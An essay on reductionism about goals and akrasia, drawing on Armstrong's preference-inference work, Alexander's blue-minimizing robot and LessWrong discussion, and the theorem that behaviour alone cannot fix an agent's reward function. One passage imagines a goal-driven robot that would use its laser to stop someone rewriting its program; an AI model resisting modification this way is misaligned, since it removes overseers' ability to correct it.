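# Are an agent's goals fixed by its algorithm? Reductionism about goals and the problem of akrasia

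## What it means to say that an agent is its algorithm

Reductionism about goals is the view that an agent has no goal beyond what its algorithm does. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine, and its algorithm is the procedure by which it turns inputs into outputs, including the steps in between. A man might say at dinner that he wants to write tonight, then watch videos until he goes to bed, though nothing prevents him from writing. A reductionist would say that his algorithm produced a remark about writing and then three hours of watching videos, and that he had no further wish to write that the algorithm failed to serve. Critics answer that he may well have had the goal he spoke of, and that his behaviour failed to express it. Their main evidence is akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best.

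Philosophers have argued about akrasia since Socrates. Artificial intelligence researchers came to a related problem much later, when they considered how a machine could learn what people want. Such a machine needs some account of what wanting is, and people often do things they say they did not want to do.

### Does, is and wants

Stuart Armstrong's *An algorithm with preferences* (2017) defines what an entity *does* as its actions or outputs in the environment, and what it *is* as its algorithm. It defines what the entity *wants* as an interpretation of what it does, and possibly also of what it is. From this interpretation, the interpreter constructs a reward function, which represents the entity's preferences by giving each action in each situation a numerical value.

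Under these definitions, the man's remark at dinner and his watching videos are part of what he does, and whatever went on in his brain between dinner and bedtime is part of what he is. Neither includes his wanting to write until someone infers it.

Armstrong thinks that people who model human choice tend to skip this working-out without noticing. They begin with a roughly rational agent who maximises some quantity u, which amounts to writing the algorithm as A(u), a procedure with a slot for the goal. In one formal set-up, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the slot is explicit: the human knows his own values and acts on them, and the machine tries to find out what they are. The values are an objective fact there because whoever built the model put them in. A brain has no labelled slot. The interpreter starts with a plain algorithm A and has to construct both a procedure and a goal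 that together give A back:

$$A = A_i(u_i)$$

The subscript is there because more than one pair may produce the same behavior. Perhaps the man ranks writing first, but his procedure is bad at acting on that ranking when videos are within reach. Or perhaps he ranks videos first, and his procedure efficiently gets him videos and also has him say agreeable things at dinner. He would behave the same way that evening under either pair. Armstrong later co-wrote a proof that competing pairs like these remain possible even when an observer knows everything a person would do.

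This suggests a third position alongside the reductionist's and the critic's, the interpretation view. It holds that people read goals into an algorithm using assumptions that the algorithm does not supply, such as what counts as a mistake. Armstrong's definition of wanting does not prove this view, because it is a stipulation. It also leaves open how much the goals people read in depend on those assumptions, since one reading of the evening might be far better than all the others.

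### Three claims inside one slogan

People who say that an agent "just is its behaviour" may mean any of three things. An agent's actual behaviour is what it does, including what it says, in the situations it really meets. Its policy maps every possible situation to what it would do there.

- The behaviour claim: actual behaviour fixes an agent's goals.
- The policy claim: the whole policy fixes them.
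- The algorithm claim: the algorithm, with its internal steps, fixes them.

To say that one thing fixes another is to say that the second cannot differ unless the first does.

The behaviour claim is hard to believe. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that does not may wander in exactly the same way. They are criticising a proposed measure on which a system has a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for this" predicts what it does. In the empty maze, that hypothesis predicts nothing in particular. If there were cheese in the maze, though, the two mice might behave differently. Each mouse's policy already includes what it would do then, just as the man's policy includes what he would have done tonight if his internet connection had failed. If he would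 have written until midnight, his policy contains something that his actual evening did not show.

The policy claim and the algorithm claim differ because two algorithms can share a policy. A program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that looks the answer up in a table can return the same output for every input, though they work differently inside. Similarly, suppose that two men would say and do the same things in every possible situation, which is unlikely for real people but logically possible. The first thinks over each evening and ranks writing at the top, then opens the videos out of a habit that his ranking does not affect. The second never thinks it over and has only learned that people at dinner approve when he says "I want to write". The policy claim implies that the two men have the same goals, while the algorithm claim allows that they may have different ones.

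Agents with the same algorithm have the same policy, so the policy claim implies the algorithm claim. The reverse does not hold, so the algorithm claim is the weaker of the two. The behaviour claim is stronger than both, provided that the agents being compared face the same situations.

This matters for the reductionist because "an agent is its algorithm" supports only the algorithm claim, which a critic can accept. The first man's wish to write could be part of his algorithm, as a ranking that he forms and a habit overrides. Reductionism needs a second premise, that an algorithm optimises only what it does. Most of the disagreement is about this premise.

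Critics who rely on internal steps also face a difficulty. Imagine a program that computes a score for writing every evening and erases it before any other part of the program reads it. The score is a real internal step, but hardly anyone would call it a goal. A critic will probably reply that a goal must be able to affect conduct in some situation. That is sensible, but it largely returns the critic to defining goals by the agent's policy.

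Attempts to detect goals in AI systems divide along similar lines, with some researchers studying behaviour and others training classifiers on a model's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that both groups must first decide what the goal is supposed to be, and that this is harder than it looks. The mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the man may want to write or to have written. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. The examples show that whoever measures has to choose a description, but not that all descriptions fit equally well, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant that failing to measure something is no evidence that it is absent. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* is more optimistic, and proposes tests by intervention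 to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from mechanisms that store goal information.

### Akrasia and its lookalikes

The "better judgement" against which an akratic person acts is a judgement about which option is better overall, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) points out, and it can be wrong. Donald Davidson, whose 1970 paper shaped the modern debate, gave three conditions for akratic action: the agent does one thing intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to him, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. Christine Tappolet, in an encyclopedia article also called *Weakness of Will*, says that writers commonly also require that the action be free and that the agent hold the judgement when he acts.

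These conditions exclude three cases that an observer could mistake for akrasia. If the man sat down at nine, reconsidered, and decided that an evening off was best after a hard week, he changed his mind and acted on his new judgment, so what he thought at dinner no longer matters. If he could not have closed the laptop however hard he tried, he acted under compulsion. If he believed it was eight o'clock when it was eleven, he acted in ignorance. In the akratic case, he knows what time it is, could stop, and still thinks writing would be better, but he clicks on the next video.

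Some philosophers doubt that this last case ever occurs. Gary Watson argued in 1977 that what looks like such a case is close to compulsion. On his account, if the man chose not to resist, or thought the effort not worth making, he had revised his judgement after all. If he misjudged how much effort it would take, he made a different kind of error. Watson concluded that the weak person cannot resist, and differs from the compulsive one only because normal self-control, which he should have developed, would have been enough. J. L. Austin's story of a college dinner seems to count against this view. The ice cream is cut into one portion per guest, and Austin gives in to the temptation to take two, without snatching or wolfing anything down. The story shows that giving in need not look or feel like losing control, but it doesn't show that he was able to do otherwise, which is the point Watson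 disputes.

R. M. Hare denied akrasia in a way that should appeal to a reductionist. He held that to judge sincerely that I ought to do something is to accept the command "let me do it", and that to accept a command addressed to oneself is to carry it out if one can. On this view, a man who could write but doesn't does not really judge that he ought to. If he says he does, he is using "ought" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense, meaning that other people would say he ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that people sometimes pay this kind of lip service but doubts that they do so every time, which seems right. Still, Hare fairly asked his opponents why, if judging an option best has no special tie to choosing it, most people find it stranger to leave the best option undone than to think one stone the roundest in the vicinity and pick up another.

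Even an undisputed case of akrasia would leave the critic with more to prove, because akrasia is a clash between action and judgement, and he needs a clash between action and goal. Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and does not do it. Few readers would say that turning Jim in was Huck's real goal and that his behaviour failed to express it. Nomy Arpaly, who thinks that akratic action can be rational, wrote that an agent's best judgement "is just another belief". A reductionist can use this remark to argue that the man believes writing would be better but does not have writing as a goal. The critic then has to show that the judgement functions partly as a goal, for example by shaping the man's plans.

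### Socrates and Aristotle

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues against the common opinion that a person can know what is best while pleasure or fear drags this knowledge about like a slave. People call certain pleasures bad only because disease or poverty follows, so he concludes that pleasure and pain are their only measure of good and bad. He can then replace "pleasure" with "the good" in "he did what was bad because pleasure overcame him". The result, "he did what was bad because the good overcame him", can only mean that the person accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good. Nobody who saw their sizes correctly would do that. But near pleasures look larger than distant ones, just as near objects do, so Socrates says that being overcome by pleasure is an error of measurement, a form of ignorance, and that no one willingly goes after what he thinks is evil. The argument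 needs the premise that the good and the pleasant are the same, and Socrates tells his imagined opponents that they are still free to take it back.

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle replies that this view contradicts the observed facts, but then concedes a good part of it. A person can have knowledge without using it, as someone asleep or drunk does, and Aristotle thinks that strong desire puts the akratic person in a similar condition. He believes in general that he should not taste sweet things, but when the appetite is present, the belief he acts on is that this thing is sweet. Saying that he knows better doesn't prove that he does, since a drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles, and Aristotle compares the akratic person's words to an actor's lines. Desire never overpowers knowledge in the full sense. Still, the akratic person acts voluntarily, knowing in a sense what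 he is doing and why, and he tends to regret it afterwards, whereas the self-indulgent person stands by his choice. The man with the videos resembles Aristotle's lover of amusement, whom people think self-indulgent but Aristotle calls soft. Aristotle does not fully agree with either modern side. He discounts what the agent says in the moment, as a reductionist would, but he also treats regret as a mark that separates two kinds of people who do the same thing.

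### What each side predicts

A reductionist who infers a stable goal from a person's past choices should expect the following.

- About self-report, meaning what the agent says of his own goals, beliefs or reasons: it is one more output of the algorithm. Where it conflicts with his choices, it adds nothing to a forecast of the next choice that the earlier choices did not already give.
- About choice: with both options open, the agent takes the one he wants more. He will not spend money or effort to rid himself of an option that he regularly takes.

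A critic should expect something else.

- About self-report: a sincere report describes a state that has other effects too. It therefore helps to forecast things that past choices would not suggest, such as an evening of writing when the internet is down.
- About choice: the agent will sometimes take the option he judges worse, with both open and his mind unchanged. While the temptation is still some way off, he will sometimes pay to put it out of his own reach.

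A reductionist who holds the policy claim can accommodate a failed prediction by revising the goal. If the man buys software that blocks video sites, the purchase is also part of his policy, and the reductionist can easily find a goal that fits, such as watching videos tonight but not tomorrow. But a theorist who revises the goal after every choice no longer predicts anything. The critic has the same problem, because if any choice can count as a lapse, the critic can attribute any goal to the man.

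## A robot that shoots at blue

Nobody can inspect the algorithm of the man with the videos, so reductionists and critics can keep revising their accounts of him. It helps to start with an agent whose whole algorithm fits in a few lines, such as the robot in Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong.

The robot has a camera and a laser mounted on a turret. It rolls forward a fixed distance, sweeps the camera around, and computes the average red, green and blue values of the pixels in the image. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the part of the world that corresponds to the blue area, and rolls on. It does nothing else. (Read literally, the program would also make it fire at a white wall, since white pixels have a high blue value too, but Alexander plainly means it to fire only at what looks blue.)

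Anyone watching would say the robot destroys blue objects. They might guess that surgeons use it on cancer cells marked with blue dye, or that the US Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. Either way, they would probably call it a blue-minimiser, a machine whose goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

### The hologram and the lens

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot doesn't shoot the projector, because its camera detects no blue there. Each time the camera reaches the hologram, the robot fires its laser, and the beam passes straight through. A robot whose goal was to reduce the amount of blue in the world would have shot the projector instead.

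Next, someone fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, so that blue things look yellow and yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist unless the person is wearing blue. Once the lens is on, it shoots yellow objects and leaves blue ones alone, rather than compensating by aiming at whatever looks yellow.

Alexander also imagines giving the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module can't access the robot's source code, so it learns about the robot by watching what it does, as an onlooker would. It concludes that the robot's goal is to eliminate blue, and perhaps decides that this is a holy quest. Teaching the module how holograms work doesn't change where the laser points. Once the lens is on, the module notices that it is shooting yellow things. It is horrified and ashamed, and wonders why it can no longer work up the will to destroy blue ones.

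This sounds a lot like akrasia, and Alexander jokingly imagines the robot asking for advice. Quirinus Quirrell, a character from the Harry Potter books, says that robots really want status and only pretend to care about blue to impress allies. The economist Robin Hanson says that the robot contains two agents, one opposed to blue and one to yellow, which might agree to take alternate days. Anna Salamon, who teaches reasoning skills, says that nobody is automatically good at pursuing goals and that the robot needs special techniques. People offer each other much the same explanations for broken diets. Alexander thinks each explanation is partly true, but all of them assume that the robot wants something, and he thinks the mistake began when observers called it a blue-minimiser.

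Alexander concludes that the robot "is a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A utility-maximiser ranks possible outcomes and picks the action it expects to lead to the best one, while a behaviour-executor carries out a routine whatever the result. If the robot was built to kill terrorists in blue uniforms, killing them was the Department's goal. The Department's programmers turned that goal into an instruction about pixels, and Alexander holds that the robot did not acquire the goal by being given the instruction.

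### No goal, or the goal of doing what it does

An observer could try to save the label by adding exceptions, saying that the robot minimises whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except holograms. Alexander calls this overfitting. The observer adjusts the description to fit each thing the robot has already done, but it is no use for predicting what the robot will do next.

Some of the essay's readers still tried to describe the robot's behaviour in terms of goals. One suggested in the comments that the robot has at most a small preference, for seeing blue and shooting over seeing blue and not shooting. Another pointed out that if the robot met a blue-tinted mirror it would shoot itself, and would then shoot much less. That need not refute the preference, since a destroyed robot doesn't see blue either. But suppose the camera is indestructible and the laser is not. The robot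 would still fire at the mirror, and from then on it would see blue and not shoot. So perhaps it prefers to *try* to shoot. But it would also take a shot that damaged its program and stopped it from trying. At this point one participant conceded that goals could not describe the robot's behaviour.

Another reader did the opposite and defined the robot's goal as whatever its program does. By this definition, the robot always succeeds. The reader said that if a bug made the robot miss a blue object every ten days, those misses would be part of its goal too.

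The reductionist premise that an algorithm optimises only what it does can therefore mean either that the robot has no goal at all or that its goal is to do what it does. The proof that Armstrong co-wrote includes a formal version of each. The two readings lead to different expectations if wanting to follow a program is anything like wanting other things, because an agent that wants something usually protects its ability to get it. Alexander observed that the robot would not use its laser to stop someone from rewriting its program, even though the old program would then no longer run. He contrasted it with a robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists, which would try to stop a hacker who wanted it to make cars instead.

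A defender can reply that the robot wants to follow its program only for as long as it has that program. This is consistent, but it means the robot could never fail to get what it wants, and we can predict nothing from its "goal" that we couldn't predict from the program. The definition also works badly for people. When the same reader extended it to humans, someone objected that it amounts to telling a biased person that whatever he is already doing is what he really wants. It is better to say that the robot has no goal. But that reading is more worrying for a reductionist to apply to people, because most reductionists want to say that the man with the videos wants videos.

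Alexander's most persistent critic in the thread, a commenter named Richard, thought that the robot did have a goal. He argued that running a program no more rules out having a goal than being made of atoms does. He drew on control theory, the study of devices such as thermostats. A thermostat closes a switch when its sensor reads one side of a threshold and opens it on the other, which looks like a reflex when the device is tested on a bench. In a room, though, it keeps the temperature steady. A candle next to the sensor will make the rest of the room colder, which is baffling until one knows that there is a thermostat. Richard held that the robot similarly keeps the number of blue objects near zero in the surroundings it was designed for, and that holograms merely overwhelm it.

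This is a fair point about explanation, since an account that mentions only pixels and triggers would not explain why blue objects become scarce wherever the robot goes. But Richard's sense of "goal" is thin, and he said that the robot does not reflect on what it is doing or look for other ways to achieve its goal. Alexander answered that he would accept goals in this sense and restate his thesis as the claim that the robot's goals depend on context and are not reflective. After that, much of their remaining disagreement was about the word "goal". The critics need a thicker sense of the word, because a thermostat has a goal in the thin sense, but it is not weak-willed when a nearby candle stops it from heating the room.

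### A robot that plans and a robot that talks

One reply to Alexander is that people, unlike his robot, think about consequences. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, doubted that this makes the problem much easier, and designed a second robot to show why. It behaves exactly like the first, but it gets there by planning. It models the world as a flat grid of cells, each with its own colour, and it always predicts that a blue cell will turn some other colour if shot. Each blue cell lowers the value that it gives to a state of the grid. In symbols, it picks the action

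$$a^* = \arg\min_a B(\hat{s}_a)$$

where $\hat{s}_a$ is the grid it predicts after action $a$ and $B$ counts the blue cells. Whenever there is a blue cell in view, shooting it comes out best. In the hologram room the robot predicts that its shot will remove the blue, fires, finds the blue still there, and makes the same prediction again.

Wei Dai asked what this robot "actually wants", given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells. One commenter guessed that it wants whichever action minimises blue cells according to its current model, and added that this probably doesn't match any coherent set of preferences about the real world. Another thought the robot would be equally satisfied by altering its camera so that less blue reached the grid.

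The two robots have the same policy but different algorithms. The policy claim therefore rules out any difference in their goals, yet the planning robot uses a ranking of outcomes to select its actions, and Alexander's robot has no such ranking. An engineer could also stop the planner from wasting shots on holograms by correcting its predictions about them, and with a good enough model it might shoot the projector. This fix wouldn't work on Alexander's robot, which makes no predictions.

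The planner gives a critic some support, since it seems to have a goal that its behaviour fails to achieve. But it fails because it has false beliefs about lasers and light, so it acts in ignorance, like the man who thought it was eight o'clock when it was eleven.

The commenter steven0461 thought that Wei Dai was asking the wrong question. He argued that nobody, including the robot, needs to know what the robot actually wants. People do care what they actually want because they have additional structure that the robot lacks, and an investigator can question that structure instead of inferring an answer from what people do on autopilot. He said that if someone asked what he wanted in some very strange situation, he might answer that he had some guesses but would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. He also denied that people are irrational to let their stated preferences differ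 from the ones their behavior suggests, because seeming to pursue something is not a reason to keep pursuing it after deciding not to.

This is close to the critics' view, and another commenter replied sharply, imagining a robot that behaves much like Wei Dai's but answers questions beautifully. When asked whom it would trust to say what it wants, it describes a version of itself that is smarter, knows more, is nicer to strangers and has better-defined concepts. It admits that the description is probably inadequate and invites the questioner to look at its source code. Then it resumes shooting at blue. A variant says it wants to make babies happy and help grandmother out of a burning building, but blows up if anyone asks it to clarify.

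The example of the eloquent robot shows that a thoughtful answer is not enough to establish a goal, but it doesn't show that people's answers are equally disconnected from the rest of what they do. The robot's speech could come from a recording that affects nothing else in the machine, much like the score for writing that a program computes and then erases. A person's answer often comes from the same processes that plan his week, so a listener can learn something about his week from it. A critic who uses steven0461's argument has to show that the "additional structure" has effects beyond producing more answers. The extent of those effects in a given person is a question of fact, and it will vary from one goal to another.

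### Two tests for pursuing an outcome

One comment in the thread contains a sketch of a test for goals. Let $A$ be what a system does and $O$ some fact about the world. The way that $O$ would turn out under each possible action is a dependence,

$$F: A \to O$$

and the action is goal-driven if $F$ helps to explain or predict it. Someone takes an umbrella because taking it would keep her dry. If the umbrella leaked and she knew it, she would leave it at home. Keeping dry is therefore a good candidate for her goal, and the more of her conduct a dependence of this kind explains, the better the candidate.

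The test also excludes "doing what it does" as a goal. The relation $A \to A$ holds trivially for every action, so it cannot explain why the system did one thing rather than another.

Let $O$ be the number of blue objects in the world. We can apply the test to Alexander's robot by comparing what the robot does with what it would do if $O$ explained its actions.

| What is in front of the robot | What firing at it would achieve | What an informed blue-minimiser would do | What the robot does |
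|---|---|---|---|
| A blue object | Destroy a blue object | Fire | Fires |
| A blue hologram | Nothing | Shoot the projector | Fires at the hologram |
| A yellow object, seen through the lens | Destroy a yellow object | Hold fire | Fires |
| A blue object, seen through the lens | Destroy a blue object | Fire | Holds fire |

The last two columns agree only in the ordinary case. The value the camera registers predicts all four actions, while the effect on blue objects predicts only one. The commenter who proposed the test had begun by saying that the robot is not a consequentialist, meaning that it does not base its decisions on how they would affect the future.

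The test is only a sketch. Another commenter asked how anyone could identify such dependences just from what a system does in various possible worlds. The proposer planned two posts to develop the idea, but later reported that a draft of the first was no good.

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave a more developed definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Their formal version uses causal graphs with variables for what happens and for the rules that determine it. An investigator can then change the rule that links an action to its consequences and see whether the rule that produces the action changes too.

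Suppose lasers painted things blue instead of destroying them. A blue-minimiser that found this out would stop firing. Alexander's robot would keep firing and adding blue to the world, so on this definition it is not an agent. The test must be applied to something that knows about the change, because a person who couldn't learn of it would also keep firing, and nobody would conclude that he had no goals.

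The verdict also depends on what the investigator counts as the system. If the Department of Homeland Security had known that lasers paint things blue, it would have commissioned a different program. The Department and its robot together adapt to what lasers do, though the robot alone does not. This is consistent with Alexander's claim that the goal was the Department's.

Wei Dai's planner is harder to classify. He describes it as always predicting that a shot will remove the blue, so it would keep firing in a world where lasers paint, and it fails the test as completely as the simpler robot. Yet it explicitly ranks outcomes, and many people would call that ranking a goal. The commenter who proposed the dependence test accepted this result and said that such a robot could be optimising the world of the grid rather than ours. One could also say that the robot wants less blue but cannot learn.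 On either reading, neither test detects a goal in our world if only a mistake the robot cannot correct connects that goal to its behaviour. If the planner could learn from its failed shots, it would pass both tests.

### Treating a program as if it wanted to win

Later in the same series of posts, Alexander uses the computer game *Civilization IV* to explain why the label came so naturally, even if the robot has no goal. He had never seen the computer opponent's code, and doubted that he could work out its next move by hand even if he had. But he could predict its moves quite well by assuming that it wanted to win. He knew not to leave a border city undefended, because taking cities improves the opponent's chance of winning. If his army had too many mounted units, he could expect the opponent to build pikemen.

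The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting things the intentional stance. One treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and works out what such an agent would do. One can also predict a system from the physics of its parts, or from how its designer meant it to work, but with a chess program or a president, only the intentional stance is practical. Alexander remarks that anyone, without knowing anything about Barack Obama's neurons, can predict that he will not drop a nuclear bomb on Toronto tomorrow.

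The obvious objection is that attributing a goal to a system can help us predict its behaviour even if the system doesn't have that goal. We can usefully think of water as wanting to get to the lowest point, though water wants nothing. In a world of ordinary solid objects, the blue-minimiser theory would always predict Alexander's robot correctly, but it would be no truer there than in the hologram room. Dennett would resist this objection, because he thinks that to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable in this way. But even on his view, the value of attributing a goal must depend on how widely it predicts behaviour, and for this robot the prediction fails when it encounters a hologram.

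Whether a goal is the best way to predict a system also depends on who is predicting. A *Civilization* player has to assume that the opponent wants to win because the code is too long to work through. Someone with unlimited time could predict it from the code alone. The robot's program is so short that anyone can do this, so no one needs to assume a goal. This favours the interpretation view to some extent, since the same opponent could have a goal for one observer and only code for another. But a pattern can exist even if an observer doesn't need it to make predictions. The opponent's pikemen improve its chances of winning no matter who is watching. A player who noticed that the opponent walked into the same ambush in every game would start to describe its habits instead, and he would have learned something about the program as well as about which description suits him.

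### Whether the ashamed robot is akratic

The intelligent side module judges that shooting yellow objects is wrong, and the laser shoots them anyway. This is not akrasia on Davidson's conditions, because the module does not fire the laser intentionally, or at all. It may believe that it could do otherwise, since it reproaches itself for a lack of will, but it cannot. An agent that cannot stop is at best compulsive, and even a compulsive hand-washer moves his own hands because of an urge he feels, while the module only watches a machine that someone has attached it to.

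So it is mistaken about itself in two ways. It believes that the robot has abandoned a goal it used to pursue, but the robot has run the same program throughout. It also believes that it is in charge. The commenter endoself described what it should conclude instead. If this program replaced his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, he would conclude that he had lost control of it, not that he now cared only about blue.

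Alexander predicted otherwise. He said that when a surgeon stimulates the motor cortex and a patient's arm moves, the patient often explains that he had an itch or that the arm was uncomfortable. Alexander cited no study, and another commenter countered with the knee-jerk reflex, which people experience as something that happens to them. People probably react in both ways, depending on how much the movement resembles movements they ordinarily choose to make.

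Although the module is wrong about the robot's past, it may by now have a goal of its own. In the story, it has adopted the quest and feels real shame. Whether anyone could detect this goal from outside depends on what the module controls. If it controls nothing, a reductionist can ignore it and predict the robot perfectly from the program. If it has a loudspeaker, its words become part of what the robot does. One commenter imagined a robot that understood its situation and, before turning round, shouted to anyone in blue to take off their shirt or run. As a reductionist expects, this robot's reports wouldn't help predict where its laser points, but they would help a great deal in predicting what else it will do to keep people from getting shot, which is what a critic expects of a sincere report.

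A reader asked Alexander whether the module could control the robot's actions or only watch. He answered that the story was a metaphor for people, and that he would go on to argue that people's thoughts and words are by-products of the processes that determine their behaviour. The robot is not evidence for that claim, because he designed it so that the module has no control over its actions. Suppose a wire runs from the module to the laser, and the module can stop the laser from firing if it makes an effort. It sees a yellow chair through the lens, knows that it is yellow, judges that it would be better to spare it, and is able to do so, but lets the laser fire anyway. That robot might be akratic, and its short program would no longer be enough to predict what it does.

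## A person whose every action is known

Alexander's robot runs a program short enough to read, and its observers still disagreed about whether it wanted anything. Even complete data about a person's behavior wouldn't be enough to settle such a disagreement. Suppose an observer knows what the man with the videos would do in every possible situation, including ones he will never face. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that she still couldn't work out what he wants without assuming something about how he turns his wants into actions.

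In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's reward function from their actions. Most of these methods assume that people do what is best by their own standards, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a job will take. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a machine could infer without prior information about which of a person's actions were mistakes.

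### Any goal fits any behaviour

In their model, a policy $\pi$ picks one action for each state, or situation, and a reward function $R$ takes values between −1 and 1. The planner, $p$, takes a reward function and returns a policy. All of the person's rationality goes into the planner, and so do all of his biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is a decomposition of $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

This resembles Armstrong's earlier equation $A = A_i(u_i)$, with the man's policy $\pi$ in place of his algorithm. The observer has to find the right $p$ and $R$, but she already knows $\pi$ exactly, so she would learn nothing by watching him for longer.

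The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call the proof trivial, since we can choose the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. They add that any planner that can produce $\pi$ will produce it from some reward function. So even if we knew everything a person did, we could rule out no goals and few planners.

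It seems right to object that a planner that ignores its input isn't really planning. But this objection assumes a requirement for planners that doesn't come from the man's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions, and they see their theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without extra premises.

Researchers already knew of two milder kinds of ambiguity. An observer can't tell a person's rewards from the same rewards doubled, but the difference doesn't matter, because doubling them leaves his ranking of his options unchanged. The second kind disappears once she has seen him act in enough different environments, provided that he always acts optimally. The ambiguity in the theorem remains however many environments she sees him in, because he may be making mistakes in all of them.

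It can also be costly. A person's regret is the reward he would have collected under the best policy minus the reward he collects under his own:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

Suppose a machine acts for someone whose reward function is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. Software that blocks video sites helps the man if he wants to write, but gets in his way if he doesn't.

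### Three pairs that always fit

Two simple planners and two simple reward functions are enough to build decompositions of any policy at all. The greedy planner, $p_g$, takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward:

$$p_g(R)(s) = \arg\max_a R(s,a)$$

One of the reward functions is zero everywhere. The other, $R_\pi$, gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

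Armstrong and Mindermann use these to construct three pairs, which they call degenerate.

- The indifferent pair, $(p_\pi, 0)$, combines the zero reward with the planner from the proof, which returns $\pi$ regardless. The man wants nothing and simply acts.
- The greedy pair, $(p_g, R_\pi)$, combines the greedy planner with the reward for doing whatever he does. The man wants to do exactly what he does, and always succeeds.
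- The anti-greedy pair, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, reverses both signs. The man wants to do anything except what he does, and his planner always takes the action with the lowest reward. The two reversals cancel out, so he behaves as before.

The indifferent pair matches one reductionist reading of Alexander's robot, that it has no goal, and the greedy pair matches the other, that its goal is to do what it does.

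Under both pairs, the agent's regret is zero in every situation. If all rewards are zero, no option is better than the one he took, and if the reward is for doing what he does, he took the best one. An observer who adopted either pair would conclude that the man has never acted against his own goals, but she would conclude the same about anybody, because both pairs give zero regret for any policy. They rule out the clash between action and goal that the critic hopes to find in akrasia, and they do so before anyone has observed the man, so the absence of such a clash in his case is no evidence for reductionism.

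The anti-greedy pair is the extreme version of the critics' view. The man acts against his goals in everything he does, and loses one unit of reward at each step. (Armstrong and Mindermann give this regret as −1, but by their definition regret can't be negative, so it should be +1.) Nobody believes this about anyone, but it fits the man's behaviour as well as the other two pairs do. A critic who infers a hidden goal from behaviour therefore also needs a reason not to conclude that the man always acts against his goals.

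### Two situations and five accounts

We can check all of this by hand in a small example. Suppose the man faces only two situations, so his entire policy is what he does in each. At his desk, he can write or browse, and he browses. When someone asks what he wants to do with his evenings, he can say "write" or "browse", and he says "write".

The table gives the three degenerate pairs and two accounts an ordinary person might offer. It treats each situation separately, so the regret is the reward of the better option minus the reward of the option he took.

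| Account | Reward for writing / browsing | Reward for saying "write" / "browse" | Planner | Regret at the desk / when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Browses and says "write", whatever the rewards | 0 / 0 |
| Greedy | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Takes the higher reward | 0 / 0 |
| Anti-greedy | 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 | Takes the lower reward | 1 / 1 |
| Wants to write, plans badly | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Browses at the desk whatever the rewards; otherwise takes the higher | 1 / 0 |
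| Wants to browse, reports falsely | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Says "write" whatever the rewards; otherwise takes the higher | 0 / 1 |

All five accounts fit his actions. The two ordinary ones rank every option in opposite orders, and each implies that he makes exactly one mistake. His mistake is what he does at the desk if he wants to write, or what he says if he wants to browse and to describe himself accurately.

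A reductionist may not want to call the man's answer a mistake. Perhaps the man says "write" because people approve of it. Then saying "write" has a reward of 1, and the last row of the table becomes the greedy row. With only two situations, "he wants to browse and to be well thought of" can't be distinguished from "he wants to do whatever he does". The two differ when there are more situations. For example, wanting approval implies that he should also tidy his flat before visitors arrive, but wanting to do whatever he does is compatible with tidying it or not.

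Adding situations doesn't settle the argument between the two ordinary accounts, though. Suppose we learn that he writes when his internet connection fails. A critic will say that his planning works well once the temptation is gone. A reductionist will say that writing is his second choice, which he prefers to doing nothing. The theorem guarantees that both can explain his behavior this way in every situation, although one of them may have to posit increasingly strange planners.

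### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a policy known as Occam's razor. Maybe the observer should do the same and choose the simplest pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing in a given programming language $L$. Take the simplest pair that fits the man, whatever it is, and call it $(p_0, R_0)$. Its program contains enough to compute $\pi$, since we only have to apply $p_0$ to $R_0$. A few more lines turn $\pi$ into the indifferent pair. So

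$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \le K_L(p_0, R_0) + c$$

where $c$ is the cost of those few lines. The same reasoning works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. All three are therefore either the simplest explanation of the man's behaviour or very close to it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove this much only for a "reasonable" language, which they define as one in which the extra lines are short, and how short is a matter of judgement. They admit that someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible decomposition and every other pair takes pages to write. In ordinary programming languages the greedy planner is little more than a loop, so the condition seems mild.

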